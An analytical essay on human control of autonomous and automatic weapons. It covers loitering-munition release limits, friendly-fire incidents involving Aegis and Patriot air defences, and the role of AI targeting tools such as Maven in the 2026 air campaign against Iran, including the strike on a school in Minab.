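If fifty weapons search 100 square kilometres each, about five will misidentify something. This matters for Deveraux's release levels because a battalion commander who launches one weapon sees a 10 per cent risk and may reasonably accept it for an important target. If fifty commanders do the same, a higher headquarters needs to know that the force should expect about five wrong attacks. That headquarters could limit the total area its subordinate units may search in a day.

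The figures assume that each weapon searches its whole area. A weapon with a single warhead stops searching when it attacks, so the risk of a wrong attack is lower if a real launcher is in the area. With one launcher at a random place in the 100 square kilometres, and a weapon that always recognises it, the chance of hitting something else first is about 5 per cent. If the intelligence is old and the launcher has left, the chance of a wrong attack roughly doubles, to about 10 per cent, and the search cannot succeed.

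The model also assumes that errors are independent, which may be too optimistic when all fifty weapons run the same software. Suppose that 2 per cent of the lorries are a local type that the software always mistakes for a launcher. The average error rate is still 2 per cent, but testers in a country where nobody drives that lorry would find no errors. In an area with many of these lorries, the error rate would be much higher than 2 per cent.

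People make such mistakes too. Work cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, and people made most of those misidentifications. He expects AI to reduce them. It may, but testers could establish this only by having people and weapons identify the same objects in the same conditions.

### Do limits set in advance amount to human control?

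Work argues that a weapon's attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgement as long as it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervising a bomb that carries 40 small munitions, he says, would take 40 operators, each with only seconds to act. If policy required such supervision everywhere, he argues, commanders might turn to less precise unguided weapons and cause more harm. Deveraux wants policy to state that planning by a trained and certified staff satisfies the standard.

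Deveraux takes the argument too far. He wants to redefine "the loop" to include everything people consider when they design and use a weapon, which would rule out "the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Every attack would meet that definition, so it doesn't help anyone judge a particular attack. Even a weapon that searched for targets over a city for a week would count as under control, because people designed and launched it.

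Work's version is better because it also requires anyone who authorises an attack to have enough information about the weapon's performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. An officer who sends a weapon into an empty valley for twenty minutes could meet this requirement, but it would be much harder to meet for 400 square kilometres crossed by roads. Work doesn't specify how much information is enough, but a strict reading of his principle would rule out many of the launches that worry his critics.

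The critics object to more than the size of the search. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a 2023 academic report, examines how unpredictable weapons challenge human control. Outsiders have little information with which to assess that challenge. For the report's companion catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, Bode and a colleague (2023) had to rely on open sources such as manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases and news reports.

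The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux quotes, argues that even a weapon that could reliably recognise combatants might not recognise legitimate targets, because whether a target is legitimate depends on context and often on politics. Leonard Kahn, another philosopher, says there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant. These objections are strongest when the targets are people. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons could be ethical in roles where the question of surrender seldom arises, and attacking radars is close to being such a role. But the context can still change while the radar signal stays the same, for example if friendly infantry capture a radar site and leave the set running.

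The history of LOCAAS also counts against relying on limits alone. Work cites its cancellation as proof of the Pentagon's caution. The weapon had a bounded search area, a library of approved targets and fuel for only about half an hour, but officials still considered it too risky. Better sensors and testing might change that judgement today, but the same limits would not, because LOCAAS already had them.

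Deveraux's other precedent is the mine, which American forces have long trusted to attack without further human approval. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because the people who lay them cannot know who will step on them years later. That experience is a stronger argument for short time limits than for general trust in decisions made beforehand.

A practical test is whether the commander can use evidence to estimate, before launch, how many objects the weapon will encounter that it could mistake for targets. This is possible for an empty desert or a stretch of deep ocean. A commander who has no idea how many lorries use a valley doesn't control what happens there just by limiting the weapon's search to that valley.

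### Stopping a weapon after launch

Some weapons let an operator intervene after launch. Janes reported that IAI, which makes the Harpy, claims operators of the newer Mini Harpy can stop an attack at any stage. The Mini Harpy combines a radar-seeking sensor with a camera, so an operator can see what is emitting the signal. This helps only if the picture arrives early enough, and an operator who first sees a clinic three seconds before impact probably has too little time to act.

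Operators should find it easier to call off a doubtful attack when the weapon is reusable. A missile that aborts has to crash or destroy itself, so the operator loses it, whereas an uncrewed aircraft can fly home and be used again.

Because jamming can block an order to stop, designers also have to choose what a weapon does when it receives no signal. If it needs a regular signal to continue, the enemy can easily stop it by jamming. One compromise would be to let the weapon continue without a link in areas that planners have found to be empty, and make it abort anywhere else.

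Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon must stop or seek input if it cannot keep to its limits, but losing its communications link does not by itself trigger this rule. A jammed weapon may therefore keep searching until it reaches its time limit. Deveraux describes a stricter rule, under which a weapon that cannot get guidance must destroy itself or return to base, but the directive mentions neither.

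The Department of Defense's 2012 version was more explicit about drones. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected if communications failed. The 2023 text omits that requirement. The practical effect may be small, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and would normally need the senior review. But engineers could read the old rule as a plain design requirement, whereas the current protection depends on somebody classifying the mode correctly.

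Setting limits is more complicated when weapons cooperate after launch. Work expects future weapons to share information about targets and divide the attacks among themselves, which would let planners fire fewer of them and make up for any that the enemy shoots down. If one weapon mistakes a lorry for a launcher and passes that on, several may attack it. But cooperation could prevent the mistake if designers require a second weapon to confirm the target from another angle. Commanders would also need to set limits for the whole group, since a cap of one attack per weapon would still let fifty weapons make fifty attacks in the same valley.

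With uncrewed aircraft, commanders can keep some of the benefits of autonomy while a person still chooses the target. Software could fly an aircraft through jamming and search for launchers, with its weapons locked until a person selects a target. If the communications link never comes back, the aircraft returns with its weapons unused. The commander gives up the strike but still has the aircraft, and the pictures it took may show where to look next.

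### What the war in Ukraine shows so far

CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine. A typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Cutting the radio link makes most drones useless, so both armies want more autonomy.

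According to CSIS, software that recognises targets and helps drones navigate is already routine in Ukraine. Under the American definition, a drone with this software is semi-autonomous if a person selected the target, as when a pilot picks out a vehicle and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the video. The drone becomes autonomous if it loses that vehicle and attacks another one that looks similar.

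Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, partly meets Deveraux's demand that headquarters keep track of the weapons they release. It helps units keep their drones out of each other's way and tell friend from foe, in a force that uses around 400 types of drone. However, it can't show a drone's current position once the drone has stopped transmitting, which is when a commander would most want to find it.

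Reports that Russia has gone further remain unconfirmed. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous" V2U drone, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements could be true, because CSIS's idea of end-to-end autonomy includes planning the route and choosing how to strike, while the American definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it select and engage its own targets. But CSIS doesn't describe an attack in which a V2U chose a target that no person had selected. Investigators could find the necessary computer and software in a drone's wreckage, but they might not be able to tell whether the crew had switched on autonomous targeting.

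CSIS wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, on its own training ranges. Russia's combat experience is a good reason to do more testing but a poor reason to field such weapons quickly. Even a confirmed Russian attack would reveal little about how many lorries the drone had mistaken for launchers, whereas testers on a range can count how often a weapon picks the wrong vehicle.

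## Supervising automatic air and missile defence

A force attacking a layered defence has to operate within its reach. Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones threaten the force's ships, airfields and troops, so it brings its own automatic defences. The two main American systems are Aegis, the radar and missile system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the Army's ground-based missile battery. Both can work as human-supervised weapons, with an operator on the loop.

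Supervision is hard because most of what flies near such a force is friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were operating, so they had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. The force's own cruise missiles and drones are also hard to identify, because they can fly much like the enemy's and often carry no transponder. Aircrews can also mistake friendly defences for enemy ones, and in the same war an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery for this reason.

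### From manual to automatic

Paul Scharre describes four Aegis settings in *Army of None*. Patriot crews mainly choose between two.

| Setting | What the software does | What a person must do before a launch | If the crew do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Pick a track and order the engagement | No launch |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Also prepares a shot at tracks that match preset rules | Decide to fire | No launch |
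| Aegis, Auto SM | Completes more of the steps towards a launch | Take one positive action | No launch |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at any track that matches the rules | Nothing more | The ship fires |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies tracks and recommends engagements | Order each engagement | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Engages tracks that meet its criteria | Nothing more | The battery fires |

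Officers write the Aegis rules in advance, using features such as a track's speed, height and direction. The crew can prevent a launch in every setting, and on an Aegis ship a key-operated switch blocks all missile launches whatever the software is doing. After a launch, the crew have fewer options. In American air-defence orders, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles in flight continue, while "hold fire" also requires crews to destroy those missiles if they can.

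Crews can set a weapon to automatic and still hold its fire. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, one close-in gun, a last defence against incoming missiles, was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The department removed the section on the ship's automatic rules from the public version, so outsiders can't tell what the ship would have fired at by itself.

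### How long the crew has

A missile detected 30 kilometres from a ship reaches it in 100 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in 33 seconds at 900. The crew has less time than that to decide whether to fire. Suppose the radar and software need 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and it must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The slower missile reaches that distance after 83 seconds. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, so it must launch by the 78th second. Tracking and classification use the first 10 seconds, which leaves a person 68 seconds to decide. For the faster missile, the person has 13 seconds.

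The time left for a person is (*R* − *m*)/*v* − *m*/*u* − *s*, where *R* is the missile's distance when first detected, *m* is the closest acceptable intercept distance, *v* is the missile's speed, *u* is the interceptor's speed and *s* is the time the software needs.

| Threat | Seconds until it arrives | Seconds left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s, seen at 30 km | 600 | 485 |
| Missile at 300 m/s, seen at 30 km | 100 | 68 |
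| The same, keeping time to see whether the first shot missed and fire again | 100 | 55 |
| Missile at 900 m/s, seen at 30 km | 33 | 13 |
| Eight such missiles at once, with one person deciding on each | 33 | 1.6 each |
| Missile at 900 m/s, seen at 20 km | 22 | Under 2 |
| Missile at 900 m/s, seen at 30 km, keeping time for a second shot | 33 | None |

The second-shot rows allow 5 seconds for judging whether the first shot hit. For a fast missile seen late, requiring someone to approve each launch comes close to forbidding the ship to defend itself. A person who can only veto launches, as in automatic mode, has no more time to decide. But if they decide too late, the ship fires, whereas in semi-automatic mode it doesn't.

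A slow drone gives a crew minutes to respond, so the argument for automatic fire against drones depends on how many arrive together. The crews in the best-documented mistakes also had more than 13 seconds, so lack of time only partly explains those mistakes.

### A crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's data tapes show the Airbus climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The officers who advised the captain thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

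The mistake began with the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the equipment stayed set to the airport's range for almost 90 seconds because someone had to change the range by hand. It picked up one military reply, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced that the selected aircraft was an F-14.

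Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although that crew member's own display showed it climbing. The senior air-warfare officer did not check the readout on their own console before passing this on to the captain. When later asked about the data, the officer said it "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" who had proved reliable before.

The captain was busy with a gun battle against Iranian small boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. He still let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line at which he had planned to fire, because it was emitting no radar signals. He learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to shoot. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the captain had less than a minute in practice to decide.

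Recent experience had also primed the crew to expect a fighter. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. Well over 1,000 airliners crossed the region each week, but ships rarely had reason to challenge them.

Crist thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. This gives limited support to automation. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. In automatic mode, the system would have applied whatever rules the ship's officers had written, and an unidentified aircraft flying straight at the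 ship might have matched them.

The investigators asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the captain's large screens and to find a way for the IFF equipment to follow a selected aircraft automatically. They also proposed exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners. The defense secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced discipline, and Iran shared responsibility, according to the report, because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. The Pentagon was judging its own ship, which is a reason to be wary of its verdict on blame, but its account of the airliner's climb is much harder to dispute because it rests on recorded data.

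### Crews that trusted a wrong classification

In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its crew of two. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The operators sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes of the accident. Programmers had based Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on those found worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, so a Tornado starting its descent could meet the criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that the cockpit probably didn't show. The Patriot battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment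 was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. The British figure is probably better for the whole decision because it comes from the accident board, but the two figures may measure different parts of the decision. The board also thought a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

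In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" but gave no order to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. That was only about one mistake for every 20,000 coalition sorties. The rate per sortie measures the danger to pilots, but a crew looking at an alarm needs a figure closer to the rate per engagement.

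Hawley blames Patriot's designers and trainers more than its operators. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the training courses never covered the problem. Crews' automation bias came largely from the Army, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The US Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. In the 2006 operational test of these changes, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according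 to Hawley. Crews had attended the training without reaching the required performance. The Defense Science Board had called for more operator control, but this helps little if crews can't judge the tracks they see.

### A cruiser that fired on its own carrier's aircraft

The most recent case with published findings also involves IFF. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. Its two aviators ejected before the interceptor hit. A second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

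TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation at length. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. When others called for a ceasefire, the crew didn't hear or ignored them. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending, and had not taken part in planning the group's air strikes on the Houthis on 21 December, hours before the shootdown.

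U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard, meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The captain, not an automatic system, decided to fire. The investigators called his decision imprudent and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The 1988 investigators had excused a captain who also acted on bad information from his team. They seem to have reached different judgments because the Gettysburg's captain could have found out about the faults beforehand and allowed for them.

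The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software, partly because the IFF fault also affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives. It has not published what happened to the individuals. A senior official told reporters that the measures could range from requalifying for a watch to proceedings under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

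Two later incidents provide little evidence about automatic defences so far. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences. But unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect a Kuwaiti fighter, and no final findings are public. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. A preliminary investigation attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed* (2026).

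### What commanders can settle before an attack

The most important choice is which tracks the system may engage by itself. Speed is a useful criterion because the missiles that leave a person no time to respond are also faster than most aircraft fly. A ship could allow automatic fire only at tracks above 700 metres per second and leave slower ones to the crew. On the assumptions used above, the crew would have about 20 seconds for a track just under that speed and about a minute for one at 300 metres per second. This rule should protect a jet coming in to land. It might not have protected the F/A-18 in 2003, because a system that misclassifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile may also get its speed wrong. Commanders can also limit automatic mode to the hours when they expect an attack and to directions from which no friendly aircraft will come.

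Crews should treat a missing IFF reply as weak evidence. If transponders had failed on only 1 per cent of the 41,000 sorties over Iraq, about 410 flights would have given no reply, compared with nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reported that encrypted IFF performed "very poorly" in that war, as it had in exercises. A missing reply is stronger evidence when the crew know that their own equipment works. If a ship's crew discover an IFF fault, they should therefore switch out of automatic mode, at least for tracks that could be aircraft, until they have another way to recognise friends.

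The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor works only if the people who draw it know where the batteries are. The Tornado followed the published return procedure, but the planners had not taken the Patriots' positions into account. The enemy can use corridors too. In 1988, air routes covered more than half of the Gulf, and Crowe argued that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in one. Frequent changes make military corridors harder to exploit but give crews more chances to miss a change. Airline routes can't change every few hours, so near them a ship needs current flight schedules and a radio that can reach air traffic control. The investigators found that American ships in the Gulf lacked up-to-date information on airline traffic and had too few suitable radios.

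Training has to include false alarms. The Tornado inquiry found that crews had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. After the 2003 Iraq war, the Defense Science Board wanted exercises to include surprises that crews had not been briefed on. The Gettysburg's watch lacked the skill to notice a loss of IFF. A useful drill would switch off the IFF without telling the crew and record how long they take to notice.

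### Whether to accept automatic fire

The argument for automatic fire is stronger for air and missile defence than for weapons that search for targets on land, because the targets are mostly objects rather than people, the defended area is small, and an attack may leave no time for anyone to decide. Patriot also did its main job in 2003, when it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and none caused damage or deaths. Waiting for a person to decide can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's close-in gun was on standby, and the ship never fired back.

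A rough calculation shows why crews fire at tracks they are unsure about. Suppose that every shot hits, that a missile would kill 37 people on the ship, and that a friendly jet carries two. Firing then saves more lives on average whenever the chance that the track is a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 37), or about 5 per cent. A crew that followed this rule could be acting reasonably even if most of its shots hit friendly aircraft. If the alternative to a missile is an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 89 per cent. The law requires more than comparing expected deaths, but the comparison shows that a setting suited to the open ocean can be badly wrong near an air route.

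The record of human supervision is poor. The Vincennes' crew had correct data and minutes to decide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had perhaps a minute and was shown the wrong symbol, and the Gettysburg captain's team could not tell him that his equipment was failing. Adding an approval step would not have changed these outcomes, because a person approved the shot in all three cases. But the two Patriot shootdowns are just as much a reason not to remove the person, since the classification was wrong before anyone acted on it.

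Automatic fire is reasonable against fast missiles, where a human check would exist mostly in name, provided that commanders keep the criteria narrow and know which of their sensors are working. The system should fire on anything slow enough to be an aircraft only if a person orders it, even though a crew that hesitates may lose the ship. Commanders can reduce that risk by posting someone whose only job is to argue that the track is friendly. On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody was assigned to check.

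## The 2026 air campaign against Iran

Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military has used AI more in its war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. American and Israeli forces began the war together on 28 February 2026, and the Pentagon called the US part Operation Epic Fury. The campaign included a large attack on layered defences, and one of its first strikes hit a primary school.

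### The attack on air defences and missile forces

The first strikes came at 1:15 a.m. in Washington, or 9:45 a.m. in Iran. Cyber and space operations had already disrupted Iranian communications, according to Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury*, a summary of an official briefing. More than 100 aircraft attacked in the first 24 hours, including B-2 bombers flying from the United States, and two carrier groups launched Tomahawk cruise missiles. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the operation. Its statement, published by the military's media service, DVIDS, as *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury*, lists the first targets as command posts of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (a force separate from Iran's regular army), air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and military airfields.

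The attackers therefore seem to have struck communications, command posts and launchers at roughly the same time, rather than working inwards through the layers of Iran's defences. Iranian launchers kept firing, and CENTCOM said in the same statement that its forces had defended against hundreds of Iranian missile and drone attacks after the first wave.

CENTCOM published running totals in fact sheets, including *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) and DefenseScoop reported other totals.

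| Date | Targets struck so far | Rough average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | Defense One |
| 5 March | Over 2,000 | 330 | Bloomberg |
| 11 March | Over 5,500 | 460 | DefenseScoop |
| 12 March | About 6,000 | 460 | CENTCOM |
| 28 March | Over 11,000 | 380 | CENTCOM |
| 6 April | Over 13,000 | 340 | CENTCOM |

It is unclear what CENTCOM counts as a target. The Intercept (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, as telling senators in May that the campaign had used 13,629 munitions. That is about one munition per target, although at least two hit the school. CENTCOM may be counting aim points, in which case one airfield could appear as a dozen targets. The difference affects any estimate of review time, because an officer can approve a dozen aim points on one airfield in close to a single decision.

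The totals also don't reveal how much of the defence survived. A White House accounting of 8 April, reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, included 1,500 air-defence targets and more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. Without knowing how many radars and launchers Iran started with, nobody outside can turn 1,500 into a percentage. Enough survived for Iran to shoot down an American F-15E in early April, five weeks into the campaign. (The three F-15s lost over Kuwait in March were a separate case of friendly fire.)

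A ceasefire was in place by the end of April, but the conflict had resumed by mid-July, according to news reports cited by House Oversight Democrats (2026). That month Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The target list supports his view, since American forces had reportedly run through most of their targets and were still under attack months later, so they were not short of targeting speed.

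### What AI did and did not decide

American officials have consistently said that humans, not AI, make the final decision to strike. In his statement of 11 March, Cooper promised that humans would keep that decision and said that AI turned work that had taken hours or days into seconds. "Humans are always in the loop in this process," he said on 16 April, as quoted in New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. No public evidence contradicts any of this, but the statements don't explain how each target reached the person who approved the strike.

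Officials have described few of the specific tasks AI performed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, testified that AI "bots" rewrote top secret intelligence at the lower secret level within seconds, so that his troops could share it with drone operators. This is closer to targeting than Manila Bulletin (2026) suggests by classing it as a bureaucratic use of AI, because the drone operators never see any evidence the software removes.

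*Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the attack, even though President Trump had just told agencies to stop dealing with the company. Sources told Lyngaas that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The Decoder, relying on earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through the Maven Smart System on the first day. American forces struck close to that number of targets that day, but nobody has shown that they were the same ones. Claude might have found new targets, or it might have had the much smaller role of ranking old ones that analysts had nominated years before.

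How much AI explains the pace is also uncertain. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, told Angelo that the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" in that form without it. Some caution is warranted because Cooper described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which means that a force without Maven managed more than half as much.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think-tank RUSI, says the degree of human oversight over Maven's AI functions in Iran "remains unclear". The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets were first proposed by software, how many proposals people rejected, or how long they spent on each.

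### Prepared targets and targets found during the war

None of the published totals separates targets that staff had prepared before the war from those they found during it. Factories, airfields and headquarters buildings don't move, so the 1,450 industrial targets in the White House accounting almost certainly already had target files, and the first day's strikes must have relied heavily on such files. Crews had to look for ships at sea and launchers that had left their garrisons. Air-defence targets could belong to either group.

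The best evidence about the second group is a remark by Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor. He said that CENTCOM had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute" over a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using it against Iran. If he meant "dynamic" in the doctrinal sense, the system could handle over a thousand newly found targets a day, but the actual number in the campaign could be much smaller.

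The main danger with a newly found target is hasty identification. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier case from the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim.

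The school in Minab was a prepared target. Planners usually have plenty of time to identify such a target, but the file on it gets old.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. It shared a block with buildings of a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and its site had once been part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). On the first morning of the war, staff were sending the children home. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war.

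A teacher who was in the yard recalled that the first missile struck at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45. Some Iranian officials reported three missiles, but most accounts describe two. One doctor said the second missile hit a prayer room where teachers had taken pupils for shelter. The strike also hit a neighbouring pharmacy.

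Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 in the first days, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report of at least 175. On 9 April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children. The two lower tolls are the most reliable because they come from identifying individuals. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although American reports often call the building a girls' school.

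Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike, although footage showed a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Reuters had already reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to the preliminary explanation, which the New York Times reported on 11 March, CENTCOM had taken its coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose records showed the school as part of the base, though a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

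An intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but accounts differ about what happened next. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) says that the military did not heed the concerns and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, writes that nobody saw the note because the computer systems were not connected. Officers made a bad judgement if they read the warning and dismissed it, but if it never reached them, the fault lies with whoever ran two databases that couldn't exchange a correction.

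### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened an investigation into the school strike in March and has not released its findings. A Senate bill would withhold much of Hegseth's travel money until lawmakers receive the unredacted findings. The week senators filed the bill, an Associated Press story carried by WOKV reported that the investigators had apparently finished the month before. In July CNN reported problems with a separate intelligence review of the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the review was delayed, while Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says nobody had ordered it.

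In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding the Pentagon's findings until after the 3 November elections. According to Crust News's summary of the Bloomberg account, the investigators blame flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. The Pentagon's report was still secret on 26 November, when O'Connor listed similar causes as well as ignored warnings.

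### Whether AI caused the error

The evidence that the strike relied on old data is strong, because every detailed account agrees on it. Human review also failed, since people kept revalidating the site for years after it became a school. An American army officer argues in Global Security Review that AI was not the likely cause. He or she says that human operators validated the strike with satellite imagery, but gives no source for that detail. If operators did check the imagery, the human failure was worse than the other reports suggest, because they missed a school that the UN mission considered easy to identify.

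There is no public evidence that an AI model selected the school as a target. The military had classified the building as a naval facility before 2019, years before Maven included a language model. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI. RUSI also calls the strike a human error, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing it.

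The only evidence tying AI to the mistake is the phrase "overreliance on AI" in press accounts of an unreleased document. It could mean that staff assumed Maven had compared the database entry with newer information when it had not, which would be partly a failure of design and training. It could also mean that a model ranked the site highly and nobody asked why, which would be closer to the automation bias seen in experiments.

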